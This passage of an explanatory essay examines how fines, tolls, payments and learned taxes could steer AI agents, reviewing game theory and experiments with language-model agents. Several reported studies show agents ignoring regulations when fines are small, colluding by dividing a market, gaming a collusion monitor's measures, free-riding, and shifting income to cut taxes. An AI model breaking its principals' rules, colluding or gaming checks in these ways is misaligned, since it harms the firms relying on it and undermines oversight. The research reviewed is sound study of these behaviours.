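The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not imply that tolls usually do harm. It also depends on the authority having incomplete information. An authority with exact information about the network, the traffic and the users' sensitivity to price can compute fixed tolls that produce the best result on any network.

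Safe tolls do exist when the routes share no links, as with the two servers. Brown and Marden find that these are variants of the marginal-cost toll, and that the best of them are set for the users most sensitive to price. If those users weigh money twice as heavily as the authority had assumed, halving the toll keeps it safe. Tolls set this way have less effect on everyone else. When an agent's task passes through several shared services in a row, the situation is closer to the network in the table, where no such guarantee holds.

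Subsidies for the less crowded routes are an alternative to tolls. *The Effectiveness of Subsidies and Tolls in Congestion Games* (Ferguson, Brown and Marden, 2021) compared the two under equal limits on their size. Subsidies gave better guarantees when all users responded alike, but their guarantees deteriorated faster when users differed in unknown ways. Sufficiently large tolls could remove the effect of these differences, but subsidies of any size could not. Intuitively, large tolls help because they outweigh delay for all users who care about money at all, so those users rank the routes in the same way. Users who don't care about money would still ignore the tolls.

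### Paying learning agents to reach an equilibrium

Some authorities cannot charge agents but can offer them money. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004) call this approach k-implementation, where k is the amount the authority ends up paying. The authority promises payments that make the desired action at least as good for each agent as any other action, whatever the other agents do. If the desired outcome is an equilibrium in which no agent randomises, k can be zero.

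Suppose two agents get 1 each if both use a clean protocol. An agent gets 0 if it is clean alone, and a dirty agent always gets 0.4. The authority promises 1 to any agent that is clean while the other is dirty. A clean agent now gets 1 whatever the other does, and a dirty agent still gets 0.4, so both choose clean. Neither is clean alone, so the authority never has to pay. The agents must still believe the promise, and the authority needs enough money to keep it if one of them chooses dirty by mistake.

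*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents that learn over many rounds. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by always taking the single action that was best in hindsight. An agent is a no-regret learner if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Many learning algorithms have this property, and the theorem assumes nothing else about how the agents learn.

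Promises alone are not quite enough for such learners. In some games the promise leaves an agent indifferent between the desired action and another, and a learner that chooses the other one has no regret. The authority, which Zhang and colleagues call a mediator, therefore adds a small bonus α for the desired action. In a game where all agents act at once and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, it pays

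- α to an agent that takes the desired action when all the others do too
- 1 + α to an agent that takes the desired action when some other agent does not
- nothing to an agent that takes any other action.

The desired action is now better by at least α in every round, so an agent that often does something else builds up regret. Agents therefore deviate in at most a fraction ε/α of the rounds, where ε is proportional to average regret. The mediator pays an average of about α in bonuses plus ε/α in compensation, and setting α = √ε makes these two amounts equal. For n agents with total regret of at most R(T) over T rounds, the theorem states that the average payment and the distance from the target are each at most 2√ε, where ε = 4nR(T)/T.

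With two agents and regret growing as √T, this limit is about 0.18 per round after a million rounds and 0.06 after a hundred million. The average payment shrinks towards zero, but the limit on total payments to each agent grows from about 180,000 to 5.7 million. Zhang and colleagues did not try to make these limits tight, so the actual payments could be much lower.

The mediator must know the game's payoffs and an upper limit on the agents' regret, and it must be able to pay each agent according to what everyone did. Sandholm's authority, by contrast, could not tell agents apart and needed only a price for each action. Zhang and colleagues relax one requirement by showing that a mediator can find the best equilibrium while it steers, if it observes full strategies and can give advice. If the target requires agents to randomise, payments alone can fail, and the mediator must also recommend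 actions.

Agents that act in sequence are also harder to steer if the mediator sees only the moves they made and not what they would have done in situations that did not arise. The mediator may then have to reward an agent for cooperating in a situation that almost never arises, so the offer must be very large to make up for the low odds. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed limit on the payment per round works for all such games. If the limit can grow with the number of rounds, the average payment still shrinks to zero, but more slowly.

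A fixed total budget cannot guarantee that no-regret learners reach the good equilibrium, even in a simple game where two agents only need to coordinate. The proof constructs agents that return to the bad equilibrium whenever the current offers allow it. When the offers rule it out, the agents choose actions for which the mediator must pay more than 0.5. With a total budget of B, this can happen fewer than 2B times. Any regret from those rounds is negligible over a long enough period, so the agents still count as no-regret learners while spending nearly all their time at the bad equilibrium. Real learning algorithms may return to it less persistently, but the no-regret assumption allows this behaviour.

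The impossibility result covers only a mediator that pays agents, and an authority that can charge them may leave the threat in place indefinitely. The temporary charge on the dirty protocol moved every agent permanently at no cost to the authority. The move lasted because those agents switched only when they gained by it, so they had no reason to leave the clean protocol once the charge was gone. No-regret learners could drift back together, because "everyone dirty" is again an equilibrium without the charge. A permanent charge above 1 would prevent that, because every dirty round would add to an agent's regret. The agents would then have to become clean in almost every round, and the authority would need no budget.

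## Do today's AI agents respond to fines?

The steering theorems assume that agents are no-regret learners, which respond to a charge because it is part of the payoff they learn from. Most language-model agents in use today don't learn from a payoff, because their developers have finished training them. They also own no money, and a fine reaches them, if at all, only as text in their input.

A charge can still change what such agents do in three ways. A developer can subtract the charge from the agent's reward during training, so that each update makes the charged actions rarer. Someone can tell a trained agent about the charge and let it weigh the cost. Or the principal can pay the charge without telling the agent, then rewrite the agent's instructions or switch to a different model.

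Training is the most direct of these, and reinforcement learners in simulated economies learn to cut their tax bills. The four experiments with language models described here all leave the model unchanged. The agents read about penalties or see the effect on their score, so the results mainly show how agents respond when told about a charge.

### Becker's condition

The economist Gary Becker formalised the classical account of deterrence in 1968, and the fine on the shared server already followed its logic. If breaking a rule brings a gain g and the offender pays a fine F with probability p, an offender who cares only about expected money obeys if

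pF > g

On this account, a rule without a penalty does nothing, and its wording is irrelevant.

The formula applies only if agents are never fined for obeying. If agents that obey are fined with probability q, their expected fine is qF, and the condition becomes (p − q)F > g. A fine of any size therefore fails to deter agents that are just as likely to pay it when they obey as when they don't.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve language models on a task where the gain and the fine are both in dollars. Each model played a cost-conscious purchasing assistant in a firm's workplace chat, where an employee asked which of five vendors should supply printer toner. The cheapest vendor charged $2,800 and delivered in two days. The cheapest vendor with an environmental certificate charged $5,200 and took a week. The assistant's instructions mentioned a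 state regulation on such purchases, and ignoring it saved $2,400 and about five days.

The researchers presented the regulation as a requirement, as a bare fact or as something voluntary. They tested each wording with four levels of fine and ran every combination 25 times per model. The agents saw the amount of the fine, but only a verbal description of the risk.

| | No fine | Small fine | Medium fine | Large fine |
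|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | None | $2,400 | $4,800 | $7,200 |
| Risk of an audit flag, as told to the agent | Not mentioned | "unlikely but possible" | "possible" | "likely" |
| Risk above which the fine exceeds the saving | None | None | 50% | 33% |
| Average compliance, certificate required | 98% | 84% | 95% | 99% |
| Average compliance, regulation stated as a fact | 70% | 45% | 84% | 92% |
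| Average compliance, certificate voluntary | 15% | 34% | 56% | 73% |

The compliance figures are simple averages of the twelve models' rates. The small fine equals the amount saved by choosing the cheap vendor, so an agent would lose nothing by that choice even if it were certain to be fined. The large fine should deter any agent that takes "likely" to mean more than one chance in three.

When the certificate is voluntary, compliance rises with the fine, roughly as Becker's condition predicts, though more agents than predicted comply under the small fine and fewer under the large one. When the certificate is required, the condition no longer predicts compliance. Without any regulation, no model chose a certified vendor in more than 8% of trials, but a requirement with no penalty raised the average to 98%. The agents may have assumed an unstated penalty, but a simpler explanation is that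 their training makes them follow rules in their instructions.

Compliance varied widely by model, from 43.5% for GLM 4.7 Flash to 89.5% for GPT-OSS-120B across all the combinations. These figures leave out trials in which the model named no vendor, so they are upper limits.

Okamoto and colleagues also tested a company policy that nearly states Becker's condition in words. The policy, from the firm's board, made low cost the top priority and told staff to count fines as part of the cost. It said a possible fine should not prevent a saving if the expected fine was smaller than the extra cost of complying. Under the large fine, the expected fine is much bigger than that extra cost, so an agent that followed the policy exactly would buy from the certified vendor. But when the regulation was stated as a fact, average compliance under the large fine was 29% with the policy, compared with 92%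 without it.

GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash came closest to following the instruction to weigh the fine. GPT-OSS-120B complied in 8% of trials under the small fine and 88% under the large one, while Qwen 3.5 Flash complied in 0% and 76%. Five other models complied in 4% of trials or fewer, even under the large fine. They may not have compared the two costs, or they may have given the general instruction to keep costs low more weight than the exception. Either way, an agent told to weigh a fine may not weigh it correctly.

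### When a fine reads as a price

The dip under the small fine in the "required" row is the opposite of deterrence, and economists have seen this in people too. Gneezy and Rustichini, in *A Fine is a Price* (2000), found that when daycare centres began to fine parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late. The usual explanation is that lateness had been a breach of an obligation, and the fine turned it into a service with a price.

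Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern most clearly. It complied in every trial when the regulation required certified vendors and mentioned no fine, in 34% of trials with the small, rarely enforced fine, and in 100% with the large fine. Gemma 4 31B's compliance fell from 100% to 48% with the small fine. Five models (GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen 3.5 Flash, Nemotron 3 Super, MiniMax M2.7 and Grok 4.1 Fast) stayed at 100% in the detailed results, although the paper's introduction describes the drop as substantial in all the models. Four others fell by 4 to 12 points, which could easily be chance with only 25 trials. Gemini's drop is too large for that, and it recurred when the regulation said "mandates" (36% compliance) or "must use" (24%) instead of "requires".

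The agents' explanations fit the idea that they read the fine as a price. In 86% of Gemini's violations in these basic tests, its answer acknowledged the rule or the fine but still recommended the uncertified vendor. However, the agents also read in the added text that audits were unlikely. An agent might infer from this that nobody cares much about the rule, and so comply less whatever the size of the fine. Okamoto and colleagues changed the audit risk and the size of the fine together, so their results cannot separate these explanations.

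With the medium amount and the regulation stated as a fact, Gemini complied in 64% of trials when the payment was called a "fine" and in 28% when it was called a "charge". That supports the price reading, but Gemini complied in 60% of trials when the payment was called a "surcharge", which sounds at least as commercial as "charge".

An authority that sets a Pigouvian charge wants agents to treat the fine as a price. If an uncertified purchase does $480 of harm and saves the firm $2,400, the efficient choice is to buy the cheap toner and pay the fine. Gemini's 34% is a failure only if the regulation is meant to prohibit the purchase. An authority therefore has to decide whether it is setting a price or a prohibition, and if it wants a prohibition, a small fine may be worse than no fine.

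Okamoto and colleagues recommend that firms using models such as Gemini leave the amounts of fines out of the agent's instructions. This may help a firm that wants its agent to obey, at least until the agent looks up the law and finds the amounts. But following this advice would defeat a charge meant to steer agents' behavior, because an agent cannot weigh a cost it doesn't know about.

### News that somebody has paid

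Agents may also learn about enforcement from what happens to others. In another test, the employee added that the firm's Austin office had just paid a $4,800 fine for a similar order, and that Legal wanted staff to keep this in mind. With the regulation stated as a fact and the small fine in force, compliance rose from 8% to 92% for Grok 4.1 Fast, from 38% to 100% for Kimi K2.5 and from 12% to 80% for Gemini. It rose only from 16% to 24% for GLM 4.7 Flash.

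In Becker's terms, the news raises both p, the chance of being fined, and F, the size of the fine, since $4,800 is twice the fine in the instructions. Even at $4,800, an agent should comply only if it thinks the chance of being fined is above one half, and one office's fine is weak evidence of that. The agents seem to have reacted more strongly than this calculation justifies.

The threat of a fine may explain only part of the effect. In another version, the Austin office had bought from a certified vendor and passed an audit, so there was no fine. Compliance still rose to 60% for Grok and 62% for GLM, and GLM responded far more to this version than to the fine. A good example, or just the mention of a real audit, was enough to raise compliance. Publicising enforcement could be a cheap way for an authority to do the same, though the experiment tested only a single message at the moment of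 decision, and the effect could fade.

### Sanctions in a two-firm market

The purchasing assistant makes one decision and never experiences the fine. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) instead had agents compete over many rounds and deducted fines from their simulated profits. The agents competed in a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two language-model agents each ran a firm that could make the same two products. They could not communicate and were told to maximise long-run profit.

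Such agents tend to collude by dividing the market, with each firm specialising in one product and leaving the other to its rival. The researchers compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each:

- no rules about competition
- a written notice in each agent's prompt that prohibited collusion and market division
- a program that watched the public market figures and imposed sanctions.

The program first issued a warning. If the signs of collusion persisted, it fined the firm 35%, then 75%, then 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum fine of $200. As a last resort, it suspended the firm. Every round, each agent received a notice about its own standing and its rival's.

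These fines can be roughly compared with the gain from colluding. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024) that the study set out to replicate, each product's price is 100 minus half of that product's total output. Suppose one firm's unit costs are 40 for the first product and 50 for the second, and its rival's are the reverse. In competition, each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each sells only the product it makes more cheaply, each can earn 1,800. Colluding therefore adds 356 a round, about 20% of a colluding firm's profit. The 35% fine satisfies Becker's condition if the firm expects to pay it in more than 56% of rounds, while for the 100% fine about 20% of rounds is enough.

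The sanctions greatly reduced collusion. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44.4% of runs with the written prohibition and 5.6% of runs with enforced sanctions. Sanctions also lowered average collusion in all six combinations of models tested. The prohibition had no reliable effect. It reduced collusion between two copies of Grok-4 Fast but increased it between two copies of GPT-5 Mini.

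Agents mostly changed course after the program had acted against them, since it issued at least one warning or penalty in 81 of the 90 runs, and 427 fines in total. The offender in Becker's model would have worked out the fines in advance and seldom paid any. In these runs, the notices mentioned possible penalties from the start, but firms learned the actual rate only when they began paying.

It is less clear that the fines themselves changed the firms' behaviour. The notices also told firms to regain good standing by diversifying across products and avoiding lasting market division, which is close to telling them how to pass the test. A fourth condition, with the same notices and no fines, would have shown how much the guidance achieved alone. The program also checked for concentration and specialisation, the same measures Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used to judge the outcome. An agent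 could do well on these measures by making a little of everything while keeping prices high. Total profits did fall by 16%, but the fines account for some of that drop.

The prohibition had only a weak effect, whereas a bare requirement in the toner experiment produced almost perfect compliance. This may be because the purchasing assistant only had to pick a vendor with the right label, while a firm can divide a market without recognising it, since making more of the product it can produce more cheaply is ordinary good business. The notice also included an instruction to choose the quantities that would maximise the agent's own profit, which an agent could easily take as permission.

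### When agents punish one another

Other agents can also impose sanctions. Economists study this with the public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a common pot that benefits everybody. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran a ten-round version with groups of four agents. Each agent receives 20 tokens a round, and every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four. An agent that withholds a token therefore gains 0.6 tokens, while each of the others loses 0.4. In the version with punishment, agents see what the others paid and can assign each of them up to 10 punishment points. Each point costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3.

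An agent that withholds all 20 tokens gains 12. The other three agents can assign up to 30 punishment points in total, and five would be enough to turn that gain into a loss. This threat works on people. In the human experiments that Teo used for comparison, contributions in the last round were about 3 tokens without punishment and 15 with it.

Among the language models, contributions fell slightly, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens across six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open family of models. One reason is that the agents often punished the wrong players. In three of the six sizes, agents that paid more into the pot received more punishment. For those three sizes, q was higher than p in the extended condition, so the penalty discouraged the contributions it was supposed to protect.

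The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, did direct its punishment at low contributors. If Teo's estimate counts punishment points, an agent lost about 0.75 tokens to punishment for each token it withheld, slightly more than the 0.6 it gained by withholding. The model's contributions still fell from 8.0 to 7.5 tokens. Even a roughly adequate penalty failed here, perhaps because these agents hardly adjust to experience. In the game without punishment, people gradually contribute less as they see others free-ride, while the models' contributions stayed flat or rose.

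Teo also renamed the punishment as a "fee", a "deduction" or "points" and found no consistent difference. This is some evidence against the idea that language models generally treat anything that sounds like a price as permission. The work is a single researcher's draft that tested small models from one family, and the pattern of who punished whom was unstable. It does not show that stronger models would fail the same way.

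*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used larger models and let them choose whether to face sanctions. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents each chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions, then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute. The instructions explained the rules but did not set a goal.

| Agents | Average contribution | Share contributing 5 tokens or fewer | Share choosing the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
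|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 0.60 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 0.08 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 0.88 |

The last three are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes agents free-ride. A typical explanation, from o1-mini, was that its group had no way to enforce cooperation, so contributing nothing would earn it the most.

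The conclusion is plausible for the o1 models but less so in general. For o3-mini, the average contribution rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. o3-mini at high effort and o1-preview were each run only once, and all the models date from early 2025 or before.

The successful groups aren't evidence that fines work either. GPT-4o agents kept up their contributions without any noticeable punishment, and the Llama agents used about one punishment for every 17 rewards. People in the comparable human experiment punished more often than they rewarded. These models apparently cooperated out of a habit from training, which is weak evidence of how they would respond to a tax.

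### What could reconcile the results

The most obvious difference is who imposes the penalty. In the Cournot market, a program applied fixed criteria, so a firm that divided the market was far more likely to pay than one that did not. In the public goods games, the chance of paying depended on other agents, which often either didn't punish or punished the cooperators. Becker's condition explains much of this once it includes q. This suggests that an authority should not expect a population of agents to police itself.

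Agents also differed in how much they had to infer. Each colluding firm read a notice that gave its current penalty rate and explained how to remove the penalty. Teo's agents had to work out from the play whether low contributions were risky. Models that fail to do this could still respond to a charge that is explained to them, which favours posted charges with clear notices over penalties that agents must discover.

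The agents' goals may also explain the different results. The Cournot agents were told to maximise profit, which a fine reduces. The players of the public goods game in *Corrupted by Reasoning* had no stated goal, and it is hard to deter an agent with fines if it isn't pursuing money. If o1-mini free-rides because it has calculated that nothing will happen to it, it may obey when it expects a penalty. The experiment didn't test this with penalties of a known size and probability, and nobody appears to have run the same models through all four settings, so these explanations fit the evidence but aren't established by it.

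### From simulated fines to real bills

No agent in these experiments had real money at stake. The toner, profits and tokens existed only in text, and a bad decision left no one worse off. The purchasing task was set in a casual chat so that the models would be less likely to treat it as a test, but they still had nothing to lose. Deployed agents also have options that the experiments left out. They may be able to split an order to stay under a threshold, pick a vendor in another state or ask a human.

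If the law makes principals liable, they would pay any real fines, and their response could matter more than the agent's. Suppose that a firm places 100 toner orders a year under the large fine, with the regulation stated as a fact, and that offenders pay 80% of the time, as Okamoto and colleagues assumed in their analysis. Each uncertified order saves $2,400 but costs an expected $5,760, for a net loss of $3,360. An agent running on GLM 4.7 Flash complied in 46% of trials, while one running on GPT-OSS-120B complied in all of them, so switching would save the firm about $181,000 a year. A population of firms could therefore respond strongly to fines by abandoning GLM, even though GLM itself responds poorly to them.

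The same calculation gives the opposite result when the fine is too small. With the $2,400 fine and a 20% chance of paying it, each violation leaves the firm $1,920 better off on average. A firm that considers only money would then keep the disobedient agent and might even replace an obedient one. Some models obey a rule even when the penalty is weak or absent, but an authority cannot rely on this for long, because principals choose which models to use.

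Selection of this kind would also be slow at first. Okamoto and colleagues found that neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would comply, so a firm has to test its agent or wait to see what fines it incurs. None of the four experiments included a principal who could react, so the response of real firms is the least tested of the three routes.

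## Who can work out the right charge?

A Pigouvian charge has to equal the marginal harm at the best outcome, and that outcome depends on what each agent would give up by changing course. Hayek thought no authority could collect this kind of knowledge. On the shared server, the right charge was equivalent to half an hour of delay only because a private server took an hour. If private servers take 40 minutes, the best share of jobs on the shared server falls from a half to a third, and the right charge falls to the equivalent of 20 minutes. The authority may not know how fast the private servers are, though the agents using them do.

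The authority could study how agents responded to earlier charges. In what is now called the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that such data can be misleading, because people adapt their behaviour to the rules and will change it when the rules change. Suppose agents hardly reacted when a job on the shared server cost a cent. The authority concludes that they don't care about price and raises the charge to a dollar. At that price, it is worth writing code that merges ten jobs into one, a response that doesn't appear in the old data.

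### Learning a tax by trial and error

Another approach is to try many charges and keep the one that works best. Doing this in a real economy would be slow and costly, so *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) did it in a simulation. The taxpayers and the planner that sets their taxes are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. A second paper, also called *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), developed the system further. Their tax redistributes income rather than correcting an externality, but as with a corrective charge, the best rate depends on how agents respond.

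In the smallest economy of the 2021 version, four agents move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. An agent's reward rises with the coins it has and falls with the labour it does. The planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, applies the same schedule to everyone and shares the revenue equally. It can observe market prices and what each agent owns and has earned, but not how skilled each agent is, so it cannot directly tell whether an agent earned little because of low skill or because it did little work.

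Training goes through these steps:

1. The agents learn to work and trade without taxes. The cost of labour starts low and rises gradually, because beginners who pay the full cost of every clumsy move tend to learn to do nothing.
2. Taxes begin with a cap of 10% on every rate, and the cap rises to 100%. The planner sets rates almost at random at this stage, so the agents experience many different schedules.
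3. At the start of each tax year, the planner picks its rates. The agents see them, work for 100 time steps, pay their tax and receive their share of the revenue.
4. The learning algorithm adjusts the agents towards more coins for less labour, and the planner towards higher social welfare. Steps 3 and 4 repeat for a billion time steps, while the planner's choices become less random.

The agents see the rates before they act, so they learn a response to each schedule. The planner needs these responses to compare schedules.

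The main rival was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which gives the best tax rate on the next coin of income as

τ = (1 − G) / (1 − G + αe)

G is the average weight society puts on an extra coin for people above that income, and α is larger when few people earn much more than that. The elasticity e is the percentage by which income rises when people keep 1% more of each extra coin. In a simple economy that fits the formula's assumptions, the 2021 planner produced nearly the same schedule as the formula.

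The planner did better in the trading economy. The 2020 planner raised the product of equality and total income by 16% over the Saez tax. Compared with no taxes, it raised equality by 47% and lowered total income by 11%. In 2021, the gain over the Saez tax on the same measure was 12% with four agents and 8.6% with ten. On a weighted sum of the agents' utilities that favours the poor, the gain was 8% with four agents and 2% with ten.

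The 2021 experiment also contains an example of misleading data. When Zheng and colleagues estimated the elasticity from past incomes and taxes, they got about 0.87. When they tried many values in the formula instead, welfare was highest at about 3. If G is 0.2 and α is 2, using 3 instead of 0.87 lowers the tax rate from 31% to 12%. Much of the gap between the two elasticities comes from trade between the agents. Only the most skilled builder earned enough to pay the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins. When that rate rose, the builder bought less wood and stone, prices fell, and the two least skilled agents earned less. A standard estimate measures only each agent's response to its own tax, so it leaves out these effects. This problem differs from the one Lucas described, but it would mislead an authority in much the same way. The Saez tax in the welfare comparison used the best elasticity,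 so the 12% welfare gain is over a formula already tuned by experiment.

### How the agents cut their tax

Agents with high incomes found that they could pay less tax by alternating years of high and low income. This works when the tax rate on each additional coin falls as income rises.

| Tax schedule | Tax on 100 coins in each of two years | Tax on 200 coins in one year and none in the other |
|---|---|---|
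| 50% on the first 100 coins, 10% above that | 100 | 60 |
| 10% on the first 100 coins, 50% above that | 20 | 60 |

The 2021 planner's schedule had a stretch like the first row. Its rates were highest on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and lower on those between 160 and 510, so an agent could owe less tax on one very good year than on two middling ones. Agents did not shift income between years in this way under a version of the US federal schedule, whose rates rise with income.

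Nobody programmed the trick, and an authority that had only watched agents under the federal schedule would not have predicted it. The planner's results already include its effects, because the agents were gaming the tax while the planner learned. The planner found a schedule that did well even though it never closed the loophole.

Zheng and colleagues say that their framework does not suffer from the Lucas critique, since taxes and behaviour adapt to each other. That is true inside the simulation, but anyone who uses the finished schedule elsewhere must assume that real taxpayers respond as the simulated ones did. The 2020 paper tested this with people recruited online, who played for money. The planner's schedule lost its 16% lead over the Saez tax and only matched it on equality and income combined, although it did better on the welfare measure that favours the poor.

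AI agents may be easier to simulate than people, because an authority could in principle run copies of the agents it wants to tax. But it would need the instructions that principals give them, which firms may prefer to keep private. It would also have to redo the simulations whenever developers released a new model.

### A planner that taxes externalities

*LOPT* (Learning Optimal Pigovian Tax; Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2023) applied the same two-level learning to externalities. It measures an agent's externality as the difference between the group's long-run reward when everyone acts as well as possible and the group's long-run reward when this one agent does something else. That difference is the tax the planner tries to learn.

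At each step, the planner observes the whole state of the game and every agent's action. It sets a tax rate for each agent, which takes a percentage of that agent's reward, and an allowance rate, which gives the agent a share of the total collected. The agents learn from their rewards after taxes and allowances. The planner's reward is the sum of all the agents' rewards, and a penalty in its training discourages it from collecting more or less than it redistributes.

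One test was a game called Escape Room. An agent that leaves through the door earns 10, but the door opens only if enough other agents pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1. Selfish learners avoid the lever and stay stuck. The best possible total is 9 with two agents, one of whom must pull, and 8 with three agents, two of whom must pull. LOPT reached the best total in both cases by taxing the agent that escaped and rewarding those that pulled. For example, if a 50% tax went to a single lever-puller, the escaping agent would keep 5 and the puller would end up with 4.

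In the other test, Cleanup, agents earn rewards by picking apples, which stop growing unless an agent clears waste from the water, a job that earns nothing. In one run with five agents under LOPT, one became a full-time cleaner, two divided their time between cleaning and picking, and two only picked apples. The pickers paid heavy taxes, and most of the cleaner's reward came from allowances.

LOPT works out the charge only because its planner sees almost everything. In a real economy, an agent's reward is what the outcome is worth to its principal, which is the knowledge that Hayek said was scattered. The planner also sets a separate rate for each agent at each moment, so this is not a shared charge in the ordinary sense. LOPT would suit a regulator less well than a company that runs all the agents itself. Its theoretical guarantee, that a planner maximising total reward learns the right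 tax, does not account for the agents' influence on one another. LOPT is in the same position as the AI Economist on the Lucas critique, because its planner adapts to the agents for as long as both keep learning.

### Taxpayers that run on a language model

In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the specially trained networks with a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, which played both the planner and 100 workers. They did not retrain the model, so all the learning took place in the text it was given.

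1. Each worker receives a skill level drawn from US census data and a short biography, such as that of an entrepreneur who resents high taxes.
2. At every step, the worker chooses its weekly hours. It reads its income, its tax, its share of the revenue and whether its last change made it better or worse off.
3. After a tax year, the planner reads how incomes and utilities are distributed, along with the best schedule found so far. It can move each bracket's rate by up to 20 percentage points.
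4. The planner's instructions first encourage it to try unfamiliar rates and later to settle on the best ones.

The most useful result for an authority is that the planner did better with a longer tax year, up to 128 steps. It reached 62.3% of the best possible welfare with 8 steps a year, 84.9% with 64 and 90% with 128. Doubling the year again brought no improvement. Workers needed about 120 steps to finish adjusting to a new schedule, so a planner with a short year judged each tax when they had barely begun to respond. The number of tax years varied much less than their length, and the 256-step version matched the 128-step one with about half as many revisions.Allowing enough time between revisions therefore seems to have mattered more than the number of revisions.

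The quality of the final taxes is less clear. The abstract reports an improvement on Saez, but in the detailed results the planner did worse than a tuned Saez schedule. Compared with welfare under the US federal schedule, welfare was 93% higher with the planner's taxes and 114% higher with Saez's. The planner still contributed to the Saez result, because Karten and colleagues started their search for that schedule from the planner's solution. Both gains depend heavily on how the simulation defines welfare, because taxes score much better when the language model judges that workers would be satisfied with them. A worker loses utility whenever the model judges that someone with its biography would be dissatisfied with the tax, and Karten and colleagues set this penalty so that being one bracket off would halve the worker's utility.

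The planner's performance also depended on the wording of its instructions. In one test, deleting the sentence that told it to settle on good rates cut its score from 84.9% of the best welfare to 63%.

Karten and colleagues suggest that elections weaken the Lucas critique because the rules then evolve with the economy. In a version of their experiment with voting, workers could replace the planner at the end of each year. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare jumped or drifted depending on who won. With three workers, two kept electing each other and left the third with about 25% less utility. Voting can remove a bad tax, but it doesn't help predict how agents will respond to the next one, and frequent changes give them less time to adapt. The workers could choose only their hours, so the experiment left out most ways of avoiding tax.

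### Predicting the response

More recent planners are designed to learn from fewer trials. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the planner a model of the agents it governs. The model estimates each agent's hidden traits, such as skill, from its past behaviour, then predicts how agents with those traits would act under a different rule. The planner can practise on these predictions before it tries a rule on the agents themselves.

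This is a sensible reply to Lucas, who objected to treating behaviour as fixed. The model treats only the traits as fixed and lets behaviour vary with the rule. But it also assumes that an agent with given traits always responds to a given rule in the same way. An agent that discovers income-shifting in its fifth year breaks that assumption, even though its skill has not changed.

A planner may also have competitors. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates several governments that tax their own households and compete for capital, which moves away from governments that tax it more than average. Each government sees only summary figures for its population, such as the average income of the richest tenth and the poorest half. With two governments, the paper's training method lowered income inequality by 5.0% and raised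 output by 4.1% compared with a standard method in which every agent learns separately. These figures compare two ways of training governments, so they don't measure the effect of the taxes. Competition between governments matters for AI agents because a principal can often move them to another jurisdiction more easily than a household can move.

### A price tied to the outcome

An authority may not need to predict the agents' response if the charge can adjust once the outcome is known. Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, which they presented at the American Economic Association's 2026 meeting, propose such a charge and call it a Coasean transfer. The name refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people could bargain their way out of externalities if bargaining were cheap enough. Each agent receives

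(a − A) × p(Ω)

or pays it, if the result is negative. The quantity component, a − A, is the gap between the agent's action and the average action. The price component, p(Ω), depends on a public outcome Ω, such as total emissions or the security of a network. The authority publishes the price schedule in advance, and agents settle up when they know the outcome. The right price is the value to society of slightly more of the action at that outcome. For a harmful activity it is negative, so agents that do more than the average pay those that do less.

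Suppose agents invest in cybersecurity on behalf of many firms. Investing an amount a costs a²/2 and brings the firm a benefit of θa, where θ depends on how serious the threat is. Each firm's investment also helps protect the others. If the average investment is A, a further unit of average investment is worth 6 − A to all the firms together. The agents know θ, but the authority knows only that θ is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 6. The best subsidy the authority can fix in advance is 1 per unit of investment.

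| Threat (θ) | Investment with the fixed subsidy | Price under the transfer | Investment under the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 7 | 0 | 6 |

The last column is the best level in each case. The price is higher when the threat is mild because firms then invest little on their own, whereas a serious threat leads them to invest enough without encouragement. At θ = 2, a firm that invested 5, one unit above the average, would receive 2, and a firm that invested 3, one unit below, would pay 2. The payments always cancel out, so the authority needs no budget.

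Fixing the quantity would be no better here than fixing the subsidy. A permit scheme that held average investment at 5 would also miss the best level by one unit whenever θ was 2 or 6, but in the opposite direction. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that a fixed price is better if the agents' marginal costs rise faster than the marginal benefit to society falls, and a fixed quantity is better if they rise more slowly. The two rates are equal in this example.

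In the general model, agents have different and imperfect information. Andrei and Garlappi prove that the transfer achieves the best result possible without agents pooling their information, and that it beats a Pigouvian tax. Agents have a reason to use their own information because their earnings depend on an outcome they must forecast. An agent that expects the others to invest heavily also expects a low price, so it gains little by doing the same.

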